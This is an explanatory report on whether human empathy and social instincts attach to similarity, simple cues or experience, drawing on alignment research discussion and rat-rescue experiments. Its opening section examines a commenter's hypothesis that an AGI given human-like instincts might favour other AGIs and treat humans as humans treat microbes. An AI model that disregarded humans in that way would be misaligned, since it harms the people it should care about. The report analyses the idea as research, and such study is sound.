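# Whether human social instincts can be separated from the beings they attach to

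## The question and the terms it needs

People tend to care most about their families and friends, less about strangers, and less still about animals, with concern shrinking as the animals become less like humans. One possible explanation is that the more another being seems like them, the more people mind its pain. Another is that a few simple features, such as a face or a cry, trigger care for any creature that has them. A third is that people come to care about whatever they have lived alongside. These explanations have different implications for whether human kindness could attach firmly to something quite unlike a human. People have long asked this about animals, and some researchers now ask it about artificial minds.

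### A dispute over dogs, elephants and microbes

The disagreement appears in brief in a comment thread on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems safe. In December 2022, Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to help make future AI safe, posted a review of his year's work there. His main project was to find the innate brain circuits that underlie human social and moral feeling. He hoped, among other things, to borrow some of them for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.

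Decaeneus, in a comment in *All of Decaeneus's Comments + Replies*, doubted that copying human social instincts into an AGI would make it kind to humans. The commenter observed that people have plenty of empathy for one another, less for apes, and less again for other mammals, which they farm by the billions, mostly without minding much. Octopuses, which are bright but very different from us, probably get even less, and microbes get almost nothing. This ranking fits a simple rule of being nice to others in proportion to how similar they are to you. If engineers copied that rule into an AGI, it would be kind to other AGIs, the beings most similar to it, and might treat humans roughly as humans now treat microbes. To prevent this, the engineers would have to separate the instinct from the beings it usually attaches to and direct it at very different ones. Decaeneus saw no evidence that human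 instincts ever make people kind to beings that are both very different from them and much weaker, and called the argument speculative but reasonably likely to describe a real problem.

In his reply to Decaeneus, Byrnes did not think that likeness was part of the rule. Dogs can be nice to humans and goats, which are a bit like dogs but look, sound and smell different to them, and Byrnes doubted that dogs even know that they are dogs. Elephants are more like humans than microbes are, but still pretty different, and he attributed their appeal to people to their cute faces and the way they move. His "vague guess" was that the brainstem, the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord, runs crude innate checks on sensory input. The check for faces seems mostly to respond to three dark blobs in an inverted triangle. A programmer who wrote such checks for an AGI could make them respond to anything,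 so the AGI could be made to find cockroaches adorable and kittens gross, for example.

Neither side offered much evidence. The dogs show that animals can be kind to other species, but Byrnes did not say whether they had grown up with the goats. If they had, their upbringing might explain the friendship better than anything about a goat's face. He also worried that adult social feelings might develop only through a great many real-time conversations with people, which would be slow and expensive to supply to a machine, or that the good feelings might come with envy.

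### Instincts, objects and cues

The commenter wrote of "empathy" and Byrnes of "compassion", both also wrote of being "nice", and some of the disagreement hides in the words.

In this report, a social instinct is an innate response or drive directed at other beings. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) uses the term for the reactions and drives that underlie compassion, friendship, love, spite and the sense of fairness, so a social instinct need not be kind. A passer-by who lunges to catch a toddler at the edge of a kerb, before having time to think, is acting on one. The object of the instinct is the being, or kind of being, it is directed at, such as this toddler or small children generally. A cue is a perceptible feature that triggers the instinct. A baby's cry through the bedroom wall gets a parent out of bed, and a crying baby in a television drama may briefly do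 the same, although only the cue is present.

Any detector that works from cues will produce both false positives and false negatives. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* gives the example of an innate detector for venomous spiders, which will fire at centipedes and harmless spiders and will miss a venomous spider that looks odd and sits still. Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, applies the same terms to sympathy, calling indifference to the suffering of slaves a false negative and strong concern for the suffering of teddy bears a false positive. Calling either response false requires a prior view about who can suffer and whose suffering counts, and the workings of the detector cannot supply that view.

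Conspecifics are members of the same species, such as two robins, but not a dog and its owner. Byrnes is confident that nearly all animals have innate sensory checks for conspecifics, because nearly all of them mate, fight, rear young or huddle in ways they reserve for their own species.

Empathy and compassion are easier to confuse, and confusing them does more damage. Prinz (2011), in *Against Empathy*, defines empathy as the experience of another person's emotional state, whatever the emotion. A woman whose stomach knots while her friend waits for a biopsy result feels empathy in this sense. Beren Millidge, another researcher who brings neuroscience to AI safety, defines it more widely as feeling and responding to the emotions of others as if they were your own. Byrnes (2024) quotes that definition in *Against empathy-by-default*, which disputes Millidge's account of where empathy comes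 from. The narrower definition is more useful here because whether empathy leads to any helpful response is one of the things in doubt.

Compassion is being moved by another's suffering to want to relieve it. A man who is warm himself and gives his coat to a shivering stranger has compassion, perhaps without much empathy. Someone who finds pictures of a famine unbearable and changes the channel has empathy but doesn't help. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes treats this second reaction as an ordinary product of sympathy, because a friend's suffering is unpleasant to witness and looking away ends the unpleasantness about as well as helping does. A ranking of animals by how much people feel for them may therefore differ from a ranking by how much people would do for them.

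The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or a society counts as mattering morally. If one person carries a spider to the window and another steps on it without a thought, their circles differ in whether they include spiders. A person's circle can also change. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) describes people who see bees as automatons until they read a blog post, or until their friends and idols start caring about bees, and who then care about bees themselves. People can also include a creature in their moral circle on principle while feeling almost nothing for it, so we can't infer which beings someone's social instincts extend to from their moral views alone.

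### What "identity" and "separable" could mean

Decaeneus asked Byrnes whether the instinct could operate "separately from the identity of the entity to which it is attached". "Identity" might mean a particular individual. For example, a father collecting his daughter from school wants her, not another six-year-old with the same coat and laugh. It might mean a kind, usually a species, so that a donor to a donkey sanctuary is happy for the money to help any donkey. Or it might mean likeness to oneself, as when a traveller abroad warms to a stranger with the accent of her home town.

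Whether an AGI with human social instincts would favour other AGIs depends on whether those instincts respond to a particular kind of being or to likeness to oneself. "Like me", as with "my neighbour", refers to different beings depending on who says it. A rule about likeness that favours humans when a human has it would therefore favour AGIs when an AGI has it, whereas a rule about humans as a kind would still favour humans. If the human instinct responds to human faces and voices, an exact copy in a machine would respond to them too, however little the machine resembled humans. This would hold even for a detector that evolved to find members of its own species, at least if Byrnes is right about how such detectors work. The mouse's version responds to the look and smell of mice without comparing them to the mouse's own.

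"Separable" is just as ambiguous. The claim that the instinct is separable from its object may refer to redirection, in which experience turns an existing mind's care towards something new, as happens to the people who come to care about bees. It may refer to substitution, in which a stand-in with the right cues triggers the instinct, as a doll does for a child. Or it may refer to design, in which an engineer could build the response from scratch with a different object, as with the AGI that dotes on cockroaches.

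Any of these could be true while the others are false. Detectors that no upbringing can retune might still be easy to fool, so dolls would trigger the instincts even though rearing would change nothing. Even if human instincts are quite rigid, an engineer might succeed by leaving out whatever makes them rigid. The engineer might also fail, even though people often grow fond of dolls and goats, if adult kindness depends on a human childhood. Byrnes himself warns in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that the same drives may not produce the same behaviour in a machine that has not grown up in a human body and culture, at human speed.

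This leaves a gap in the argument from microbes. The fact that nobody is kind to microbes is evidence about redirection and substitution in humans, but the worry was about design. A conclusion about design requires a further premise about which parts of the human instinct a copy would have to keep.

### Why the decline does not settle the matter

Even if human concern falls in roughly the order that Decaeneus proposed, that order supports a rule of likeness only if likeness is the main thing that changes between humans and microbes, but many other things change too.

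From apes to octopuses to microbes, faces become less like human ones. An ape has forward-facing eyes and a mobile mouth, an octopus has eyes but nothing laid out like a human face, and a microbe has no face. Familiarity falls too. People live among people and see apes in zoos and films, but most city dwellers seldom meet a live pig, and nearly all bacteria are too small to see without a microscope. Signs of suffering also become harder to read, and most people think bacteria don't suffer. Someone who ignores bacteria for that reason may still care about all suffering equally.

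Usefulness is another factor. A pig is worth money dead, many microbes cause disease, and neither can return a favour or take revenge. Earlier in the thread, Decaeneus suggested that people may behave well largely because they fear punishment by others. If so, the ranking partly reflects who can punish. But weakness cannot be the whole explanation, because newborn babies are among the weakest humans and receive the most care.

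The microbes are the least informative case on the list. They rank last for likeness, but also for faces, familiarity and signs of feeling, so every account predicts that people will ignore them.

The rule of likeness fits less well in the middle of the scale. Dogs and pigs are equally distant relatives of humans, yet plenty of people who would never hurt a dog eat pork. Rats are more closely related to us than elephants are, but get far less affection. A defender of the rule can say that affection depends on perceived likeness rather than descent, and that people see something of themselves in dogs and elephants. That may well be true, but researchers would have to measure perceived likeness separately from affection. Otherwise, "it seems like us" is only another way of saying that we are fond of it.

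Concern can also fail for reasons that have little to do with likeness, even between humans. *Social drives 1* lists five: not paying attention to the other person; paying attention without registering a person, as when staring at a deformity; seeing an enemy; seeing someone unimportant; and believing the other is doing fine. Only the failure to register a person comes close to a judgement of likeness, but any of the five could weaken concern for animals. Shoppers rarely think about pigs when they buy bacon, and those who do may assume the pigs had decent lives.

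### What would count as evidence

A useful test has to separate these factors. It might keep a creature's appearance fixed and change how similar people believe it is to them, keep those beliefs fixed and present the creature without a face, or change who a young animal grows up with.

| Account | A result in its favour | A result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity: care rises with how like oneself the other seems | People help a sufferer more after learning that it resembles them, while its appearance, familiarity and need stay the same | Care goes reliably to beings that seem very unlike the carer, or stays level when perceived likeness changes |
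| Cue: innate detectors of simple features switch care on | A face-like pattern or a cry draws care to an object that the observer knows to be lifeless | Care follows beliefs about the other and hardly changes when the cue appears or disappears |
| Experience: care goes to whatever one grew up with, lives with or has learned to link with reward | Young animals that grow up with another species attach to it and neglect their own | Animals that have never met their own kind prefer it at first sight, or long contact with another kind changes nothing |

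Few real results will be this clean, because the similarity and cue accounts overlap. A detector for human faces responds to things that look human, so care would rise with likeness even if nothing in the carer's brain measured that likeness. Byrnes's more recent position brings the two accounts closer still. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* attributes sympathy to innate heuristics for detecting members of one's own species, related to faces, gaits, speech sounds and soft touch. These heuristics reliably include family members and exclude bacteria, but individuals and cultures differ over cases in between, such as flies. Byrnes adds that "generalization" is too simple a word for how people respond to these cases, since they also decide, without noticing it, whether to empathise or shut someone out, partly according to which feels better. Variation between cultures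 is also expected under the experience account, so it does not favour his view in particular.

It is also possible that each account is right about a different instinct. A parent's attachment to one child, a stranger's reaction to a crying baby and a traveller's fondness for people from home may not share a mechanism, so a result about one may not apply to the others.

How much evidence is enough depends on the claim. A single solid case of lasting, costly care for a very different and much weaker creature would refute the claim that human instincts never produce such kindness. An engineer would need far more than one case, because the care would have to attach to humans every time and not to teddy bears. In the reply to Decaeneus, Byrnes called false positives as big a problem as false negatives.

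## Three accounts of how the brain selects whom to care about

### What evolution requires and what it leaves open

Helping costs time, food and sometimes life, so it is not obvious how a tendency to help others could have spread. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the standard explanation in 1964. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives will often benefit copies of itself, because relatives are likely to carry the same gene. Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours such help when

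rb > c.

*No evidence for kin recognition in a passerine bird* defines r as the genetic relatedness of the two animals, b as the benefit to the recipient, and c as the cost to the helper. Benefit and cost are measured in fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring.

Suppose a bird's alarm call costs the caller one chick on average and saves three of the listener's. If the listener is a full sibling, r is 1/2, so rb is 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1, and selection favours the call. If the listener is a cousin, r is 1/8 and rb is 0.375. The call would have to save more than eight of the cousin's chicks for selection to favour it. *Multiple social encounters can eliminate Crozier's paradox and stabilise genetic kin recognition*, a theoretical study, gives these values of r and also allows for competition. If the surviving chicks crowd out other young, and the caller's relatedness to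 those young is 1/4, the net gain from helping even a full sibling is 1.5 − 1 − (3 − 1) × 1/4, which is zero.

The r in Hamilton's rule counts only the genetic overlap beyond what two random members of the population would have, so the rule is not a genetic version of the similarity account. Any two humans share more than 99 per cent of their DNA, and if r counted all of it, selection would favour kindness to nearly everyone alive. Because a human stranger has an r of about zero, the rule gives no reason to expect less concern for apes than for strangers, or for octopuses than for apes.

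The rule also doesn't describe a calculation that the brain performs. Animals can't inspect each other's genes, so selection can only equip them to respond to perceptible cues that usually accompanied kinship among their ancestors, such as sharing a nest. According to *Does the Structure of Female Rhesus Macaque Coo Calls Reflect Relatedness*, familiarity can explain most reports of monkeys and apes favouring relatives on their mother's side. *Kin recognition for incest avoidance in Damaraland mole-rats, Fukomys damarensis* describes an experiment in which every female paired with an unfamiliar male produced a litter and no female paired with a familiar male did. Whether the male was related to her made no difference to the number of pups. The experiment tested mating rather than care, but the females were clearly responding to familiarity rather than to kinship itself. Human siblings may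 use similar cues. In *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*, living together influenced sibling relations more than genetic relatedness did.

The brain could also have evolved to use likeness as a cue. In phenotype matching, an animal compares a stranger's looks or smell with its own or with those of a relative it knows. Some rodents treat relatives differently from non-relatives even when they grew up apart, which familiarity cannot explain. *Mandrill mothers associate with infants who look like their own offspring* reports a case in monkeys, but those mothers compare infants with their offspring rather than with themselves. According to the paper, animals other than humans probably get few chances to learn what their own faces look like.

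Genetic badges of kinship can also stop identifying kin. If animals help whoever carries the same badge, those with common badges receive more help, and these badges spread until nearly every animal has them. *Multiple social encounters* finds that recognition by such badges can last only if something keeps the rare ones in the population.

Kin selection is compatible with a brain that responds to likeness, simple features or familiarity. Whichever cue the brain uses, the instinct will respond to that cue rather than to actual kinship when the two don't match, as when two unrelated children grow up in one house.

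### Similarity: pain that spills over

In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Millidge (2023) starts from the problem that any learning brain has only a few simple innate rewards, such as the taste of sugar or the pain of a burn, but has to judge endlessly varied situations. Since it cannot try them all, it learns a reward model, which predicts how good or bad a situation will be for the learner. The reward model gets its input from a world model, the brain's learned picture of what is going on, which represents similar situations by similar patterns of activity.

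"My hand is burning" and "her hand is burning" are similar situations, so a world model with a general concept of burning will use much the same pattern for both. Once the reward model has learned that the first is bad, it will tend to predict that the second is bad too, even though nothing has happened to the observer. Millidge calls this "proto-empathy" and regards it as a by-product of learning, which evolution could later strengthen or suppress but did not have to produce separately. A brain that avoided it altogether would need separate concepts of burning, eating, falling and so on for itself and for everyone else. He thinks this would take at least twice the storage and twice the experience.

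A small model with made-up numbers shows the mechanism. Each situation has up to three features, "hurt", "me" and "other", and the model predicts how good or bad it is by adding the weights of the features present. The model learns only from examples of one's own pain, in which "hurt" and "me" are present and the value is −10. Many weights would fit this. If "hurt" carried the full −10, the model would predict −10 for another's pain too, and if "me" carried it, the model would predict 0. If the model starts with every weight at zero and corrects its errors in small steps, it arrives at the smallest weights that fit (those with the lowest sum of squares), which are −5 for "hurt" and −5 for "me". "Other" never appears in the examples, so its weight stays at 0. Another's pain combines "hurt" and "other", so the model predicts −5 for it.

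We can bring in likeness by adding eight features that describe the learner, such as having hands, a face and speech. When the learner is in pain, these eight are now present along with "me" and "hurt", and each of the ten gets a weight of −1. A human stranger in pain shares all of them except "me" and scores −9. A dog in pain that shares five of the eight scores −6, counting "hurt", and an octopus that shares one scores −2. This is roughly the ranking that Decaeneus described, and the learner produces it after learning only from its own interests.

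But the ranking is fragile, because the learner also spends much of its life without pain. If it learns that its own comfort has a value of 0, all of the −10 moves to "hurt", and the model predicts −10 for the stranger, the dog and the octopus alike. Likeness then matters only if it affects how strongly each one's injury activates the concept "hurt". A dog's yelp may activate it more strongly than an octopus's change of colour does, but that could be because people recognise the sign rather than because dogs resemble people overall.

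Millidge draws three predictions from his theory. Empathy should rise with similarity, vary by degrees rather than switch on and off, and depend on how well the world model and the reward model generalise. To support the first, he cites research showing that people's empathy for a species correlates closely with how long ago its lineage split from ours. He also expects something like empathy in nearly all mammals, because they share a basic brain design. Since the theory makes empathy a product of reward learning, it also implies that damage to one should affect the other, and he points out that psychopaths often learn poorly from punishment and have blunted emotions in general.

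### The objection from tofu and feta

Byrnes objects in *Against empathy-by-default* that ordinary learning should remove the spillover. Tofu and feta look alike, so a child who likes tofu might expect to like feta, but after tasting it the child develops separate feelings about each. Similarly, when I eat tofu I should chew and I end up full, whereas when Ahmed eats it I taste nothing and stay hungry. Each time the reward model predicts pleasure from Ahmed's meal and none arrives, it corrects its prediction.

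In the small model, this amounts to adding the experience that another's pain costs the observer nothing:

| What the learner has experienced | Weight of "hurt" | Weight of "me" | Weight of "other" | Prediction for another's pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own pain (−10) | −5 | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Its own pain (−10) and its own comfort (0) | −10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Its own pain (−10) and another's pain (0) | −10/3 | −20/3 | 10/3 | 0 |

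In the last row, "hurt" still has a negative weight, but "other" now cancels it exactly.

In the model, some spillover can also survive if the learner has no feature for the combination of "me" and "hurt". Suppose it meets all four cases: its own pain and comfort, and another's pain and comfort. No set of three weights fits them all, and the closest fit, by least squares, still predicts −2.5 for another's pain. If the learner has one more feature, present only when "me" and "hurt" occur together, it can fit every case perfectly and the spillover vanishes. Millidge's argument about storage does not rule out this feature, because it leaves the general concept of pain intact and does not require a second copy of everything. Byrnes objects that a brain has to distinguish its own meals and injuries from other people's anyway to predict what will happen next, and he seems right on this point.

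He grants that some spillover will occur before learning corrects it. A baby who loves hugs may briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. He also accepts that the overlap in meaning is permanent, since the thought "Ahmed is happy" will always activate some of the same brain cells as "I am happy". He denies only that this overlap produces a lasting wish for Ahmed to be happy.

Millidge gave Byrnes two replies in the comments on *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*. The first was that empathy does fade, because people become less sensitive to others' pain and pleasure as they see more of them. Byrnes had suggested that someone who watched people being punched every day might stop wincing mainly by learning to direct attention elsewhere. Millidge thought this less likely, because people would then seek out pleasant empathy, which also seems to fade. His second reply was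 that where empathy persists, the brain turns the spillover into real reward. The signal might pass to a region that checks whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and the brain might then issue a reward or a punishment based on the result. Byrnes asked how that region could distinguish friends from enemies.

The second reply is a substantial concession, because if lasting sympathy depends on a further mechanism that supplies real rewards, a reward model alone is not enough to produce it. Millidge can still argue that the spillover gave evolution something to build on, and Byrnes makes a similar claim about the overlap in meaning.

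The spillover may also last longer in reflexes than in desires. Byrnes observes that tensing one's stomach unnecessarily does almost no harm, while failing to tense it before a blow can cause serious injury. Tensing at every flash at the edge of vision is worthwhile even if only 2 per cent of flashes precede a blow, so the brain should be slow to unlearn the reaction. Millidge likewise separates a system that predicts bodily reactions from one that learns what to seek and avoid. People might therefore wince at a stranger's injury all their lives without ever wanting to help.

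### The perception-action model

The psychologist Stephanie Preston and the primatologist Frans de Waal proposed the perception-action model, the best-known relative of Millidge's theory. In this model, seeing someone in a certain state activates the observer's own representation of that state, so a woman who sees her brother limp draws on her own experience of limping. Millidge calls his theory very similar, but adds that the brain learns to map other people's states to its own through ordinary learning rather than a specially evolved ability.

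Byrnes's objection has less force against the perception-action model than against Millidge's. He agrees that people map others' states onto concepts they have formed from their own, but he disputes the step from recognising a state to caring about it. A torturer can understand a victim's pain very well without caring about it. The perception-action model therefore needs something more to explain compassion, although it may explain empathy adequately.

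A more speculative variant reverses the order in which people come to understand themselves and others. *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* suggests that our ancestors first evolved circuits for predicting other apes and later reused them to predict themselves. The same circuits would then predict both a companion's feelings and one's own, and the brain would act on both predictions unless something blocked it. This would make empathy the default towards anything a person models as similar. As the essay acknowledges, it is puzzling that sharing others' feelings should be automatic if it depends on working out what they feel, which seems to take deliberate effort.

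### Cues: Byrnes's circuit step by step

*Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which Byrnes revised heavily in May 2026, proposes that innate circuits determine when the brain treats a feeling as someone else's and how it responds. He is sure of the early steps, feels fairly good about the middle ones, and calls the final circuit for compassion and spite speculative and at best oversimplified.

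Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, which includes the cortex, and a "Steering Subsystem" in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which the genes mostly specify and which issues rewards. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes and endorses the same division. Everything a man knows about his friend Zoe is in the learning part, in connections that no gene could have labelled before he met her. The account therefore has to explain how the news that she is miserable reaches the steering part in a form it can use.

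The process starts when the innate detectors for members of one's own species trigger what Byrnes calls the social attention reflex. He called it the "thinking of a conspecific" flag until April 2026, when he renamed it because the response is quick, brief and involuntary, like a startle. There is direct evidence of such a detector in at least one fish. In *Visual recognition of social signals by a tectothalamic neural circuit*, Kappel, Förster and colleagues (2022) traced the brain response that makes young zebrafish seek company when they see movement like their own. Byrnes guesses that the human reflex sits somewhere in the hypothalamus, and proposes finding it by following the nerve connections that lead out of a face detector.

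Next, learned predictors extend the reflex beyond what the detectors can pick up. A spider triggers an innate alarm, and a predictor learns which thoughts and sights tend to accompany that alarm. Hearing that a spider is behind you is then enough to set it off. In the same way, the social attention reflex can fire when the man thinks about Zoe, even if she is in another country. Byrnes is sure of this step. The predictors also allow care to reach beings that the detectors would miss, as long as learning has linked those beings with the reflex.

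A third step gives the steering part a way to read feelings. Some predictors learn which of the cortex's concepts go with the body's actual states, such as pain or excitement. They learn only while the person is attending to his own body. When he reads a novel whose hero is in a rage, for example, the concept of rage is active in his cortex, but his body is at most slightly angry. A predictor that learned from this moment would link the concept to the wrong bodily state. Byrnes rewrote this part of his account in May 2026 after his own earlier example confused him.

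He also uses this restriction to answer his own objection about tofu. In the small model, it means the learner never trains on another's pain. The predictor keeps treating the concept of pain as a sign of pain, no matter who is in pain, because the brain never marks that response as a mistake.

The next step is a brief simulation of another's feeling. When Zoe walks in, the social attention reflex draws the man's attention to her and, for a fraction of a second, away from his own bodily sensations. His active concepts of feelings then come to reflect what he sees and knows of her instead of his own state. If she looks tense, the concept of tension becomes active and the predictor responds. A gate that opens only during the reflex lets the signal through, so the steering part can treat it as information about her. Byrnes warns that "simulation" may be too grand a word, since the thought of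 Zoe only has to bring the thought of tension with it. The steering part can use feelings but not facts, such as the fact that Zoe is looking at a saxophone.

The remaining steps turn the signal into a motive, and they are the most conjectural. A friend-or-enemy setting determines the sign. If Zoe is a friend, her pleasure feels good and her displeasure feels bad, which is compassion. If she is an enemy, her displeasure feels good, which is spite. Physiological arousal then acts roughly as a multiplier. A man may like his neighbour and his boss equally but react more strongly to how the boss seems to feel, because encounters with the boss matter more to him. Suppose someone's distress counts as −4. With the setting at +1 for a friend and arousal at 0.5, the observer feels −2. If arousal rises to 1.5, he feels −6, and if the setting then flips to −1 for an enemy, he feels +6. The numbers are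 only illustrative, and Byrnes does not think the brain's arithmetic is so simple. Very high arousal, for example, may be unpleasant whatever the other person feels.

Although no step measures likeness to oneself, likeness may still matter at the simulation step. A person can attribute to others only feelings he has concepts for, and he formed those concepts from his own body. If a very alien creature's distress looks like nothing he has felt or learned to recognise, the circuit may fail to simulate it even when the creature has his full attention.

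The evidence for the circuit as a whole is thin. Byrnes mentions experiments in which rats choose a path in a maze that benefits another rat, or free trapped rats they feel friendly towards, but he says simpler mechanisms could explain both, such as an innate liking for another rat's happy squeaks. He notes that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions, which counts against any version of the cue account that relies on sight alone. When a reader suggested that someone who saw no human face for months should lose the ability to sympathise, he declined to make that prediction, because learned concepts might take far longer to drift. This answer is reasonable, but it removes one possible test of the theory.

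### Experience: imprinting, familiarity and learned reward

The experience account covers several kinds of learning that could attach care to a particular being. These kinds differ in how easily that care could later shift to a different target.

Imprinting is the most rigid of the three accounts. Goslings follow an object that they see 13 to 16 hours after hatching. This is nearly always their mother, but it can be a boot or a box. Byrnes (2022), in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, sketches how a brain could do this. During those few hours, a crude innate detector signals that something motherlike is in view, and a predictor learns exactly what it looks like. The learning then stops permanently, and the predictor rewards the gosling for staying near whatever matches. Byrnes offers this as a plausible design and admits that he has not read deeply about imprinting. If it is about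 right, a gosling's attachment depends on both an innate cue and experience, but experience alone determines which object it follows afterwards.

Familiarity can also work by removing fear. In another of Byrnes's sketches, a small child's brain detects an unfamiliar adult and reacts with alarm by default. The adult stays, produces a toy and does nothing frightening. A predictor learns to predict play instead of danger, and by the third visit the child is pleased to see the visitor. This kind of learning can happen at any age, so it could in principle make almost any harmless companion welcome. But feeling safe with someone is not the same as caring about them, and the sketch does not explain how the child would come to be upset if the visitor were hurt.

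Learned reward could be part of the explanation. People come to like whatever accompanies good things, such as a jumper, a computer or a person who feeds them when they are hungry. In Byrnes's circuit, liking someone may shift that person towards the "friend" setting, after which their feelings begin to matter. He regards this as one influence among many.

A stronger version holds that people learn kindness itself because it benefits them. A commenter on *Against empathy-by-default* argued that being nice gets people good results in almost every setting, so with a little innate help they would learn to value it. Byrnes replied that people drop habits once the reason for them is gone. Driving was illegal and dangerous for him throughout his childhood, but he started without hesitation once he was old enough. By this reasoning, someone who is kind only because it benefits them should stop just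 as readily when it no longer does.

Matthew Barnett, another commenter, thought that people turn some useful habits into moral principles, which then outlast the circumstances that made the habits useful. He predicted that if slaughtering animals became illegal and taboo, most people would come to believe that hurting animals is wrong. Byrnes objected that using a bookmark is also useful, but nobody considers it a moral duty. Barnett answered that he meant only some habits, probably those that people learn to see in moral terms and that help them earn trust. With that restriction, his view is close to Byrnes's belief in an innate drive to follow the norms of people one admires. On either view, experience could lead people to care about very different animals, but through the influence of other people rather than contact with the animals.

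### Where the predictions differ

Four cases help distinguish the accounts. A young animal that grows up with another species resembles its own kind but is more familiar with the other species. A cute but distantly related species has appealing features but is neither close kin nor familiar. A human enemy resembles us and has a human face but shows us little goodwill. A suffering animal without a face has few of the usual cues, although an observer may know it is in pain.

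Hostility toward enemies is the weakest test, because every account can explain it. Millidge thinks people learn to suppress an automatic response. He cites a brain-imaging study of Israeli and Palestinian adolescents, in which the response to the other side's pain rose at first and then fell. Byrnes relies on the friend-or-enemy setting, which is innate, although who counts as an enemy depends largely on experience. The two explanations differ mainly in timing and in what remains afterwards, since suppressing the response should leave indifference to an enemy's pain, while reversing it should leave pleasure. Millidge accepts that schadenfreude also occurs, so the difference in what remains is only one of emphasis.

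Fostered animals pose a problem for the similarity account because an animal that doesn't know what it looks like may treat its foster family as the beings most like itself. The account would then predict the same behaviour as the experience account. The clearest results would come from animals that have an independent way of knowing their own features, such as smell.

| Case | Similarity account | Cue account, in Byrnes's version | Experience account |
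|---|---|---|---|
| A fostered animal | Favours its own species, unless it has come to represent itself as one of its foster family | Responds to the innate signs of its own species at first meeting, and may also learn to respond to its foster family | Favours its foster family and treats its own species as strangers |
| A cute but distant species | Gets little care, because it is unlike the observer | Gets immediate care if its face, voice or movements trigger the detectors | Gets little care until people live with it or link it with something good |
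| An enemy of one's own kind | Gets an initial empathic response, which the observer may learn to suppress | Triggers the social attention reflex, but the enemy setting makes its suffering pleasant | Gets hostility or care according to past dealings, so an old friend on the other side may still get care |
| A faceless animal that suffers | Gets care as far as the observer represents its pain as like his own | Gets little care unless a cry, a movement or a learned association triggers the reflex | Gets care mainly from people who have kept it or spent time with it |

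## Animals and people raised among other kinds or other families

Animals normally grow up with their own kind, so the effects of species and companionship are hard to separate. Researchers can separate them by giving newborns to a mother of another strain or species, or by changing an animal's companions later, and then observing whom the animal approaches, mates with or helps. Most of these experiments measure attachment or mating. The rat experiments come closest to measuring care, because they give a rat the chance to help another rat in trouble.

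### Rats that free a trapped stranger

Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014), in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, put a rat into a small arena for an hour a day over twelve days, with another rat shut in a clear plastic tube at the centre. The free rat could release the other by pushing a weighted door off the end of the tube. If it had not done so after 40 minutes, the experimenter opened the door halfway so that the trapped rat could get out. Nobody trained the free rat or gave it food for succeeding. A rat counted as an "opener" if it freed the other at least three times, including two days in a row.

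All the free rats were male Sprague-Dawleys, a white laboratory strain. The trapped rat was either another Sprague-Dawley or a Long-Evans, which is black and white.

| What the free rat had experienced | Trapped rat | Openers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared a cage with the trapped rat | Sprague-Dawley cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| Lived only with its own strain | Sprague-Dawley stranger | 10 of 12 |
| Lived only with its own strain | Long-Evans stranger | 4 of 16 |
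| Shared a cage with the trapped rat | Long-Evans cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| Shared a cage for about two weeks with a different Long-Evans | Long-Evans stranger | 8 of 12 |
| Grew up from birth with Long-Evans rats | Long-Evans stranger | 5 of 8 |
| Grew up from birth with Long-Evans rats | Sprague-Dawley stranger | 1 of 8 |

Sprague-Dawley rats freed trapped strangers of their own strain about as often as they freed cagemates, so they did not need to know a rat to help it. They mostly left Long-Evans strangers in the tube unless they had once lived with a Long-Evans rat. Two weeks with one was enough to make them free Long-Evans strangers, even after they had moved back in with a Sprague-Dawley. Experience with one individual therefore changed how they treated others of its kind.

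For the last two rows, the team placed two newborn Sprague-Dawley pups in each of sixteen Long-Evans litters and removed one of them about six days later, before its eyes had opened. The remaining pup grew up with a Long-Evans mother and littermates, and after weaning it shared a cage with a Long-Evans brother. At two months old, only one of the eight rats tested with their own strain became an opener. That rat had spent the longest with another Sprague-Dawley pup, and was the only one that had been with one after its own eyes opened.

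This is some evidence against the similarity account. A rat smells itself all its life, so it could in principle have recognised the white strangers as like itself, but if it did, the likeness didn't lead it to help.

The fostering result is weaker than it looks, though. Five of eight against one of eight is a difference of only four rats. The paper's chi-square test gives a probability of 0.04 that chance would produce a difference so large, but that test is unreliable with groups this small. Fisher's exact test on the same counts gives about 0.12. The difference between fostered and ordinary rats is much firmer, since ten of twelve ordinary rats freed Sprague-Dawley strangers (about 0.005 on the exact test). But the fostered rats were also more anxious, which could account for some of that difference. They spent 33 seconds of every minute in the corners of an open arena, against 25 for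 the others, and those that learned to open the door started around the eighth day instead of the fourth or fifth. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether fostering alone caused the anxiety without testing rats fostered by mothers of the same strain.

The two-week cage-sharing experiment is cleaner than the fostering one because its rats had an ordinary infancy. It shows that experience can lead rats to help a new kind as well as those they already help. The evidence that rats don't help their own kind without such experience comes from the eight fostered animals.

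Both strains are also the same species, so an innate detector for rats in general could respond to either. None of these results therefore shows whether a rat raised by mice would free a mouse.

### Company or concern

In the standard test, the two rats spend the rest of the hour together once the door is open, so the free rat may simply want company. Silberberg, Allouch and Sandfort (2014) pursued this objection in *Desire for social contact, not empathy, may explain “rescue” behavior in rats*. The group that devised the test had already reported that rats kept opening the door when the other rat escaped into a separate space. But *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* points out that those rats had all done the standard version first and might have kept expecting company out of habit. Silberberg and colleagues ran the separated version with rats new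 to the task, which took significantly longer to open the door than rats that got company by opening it. In another condition, rats kept working at a door that never released anyone. Trapped rats also often went back into the tube voluntarily, which suggests they may not have found it very distressing.

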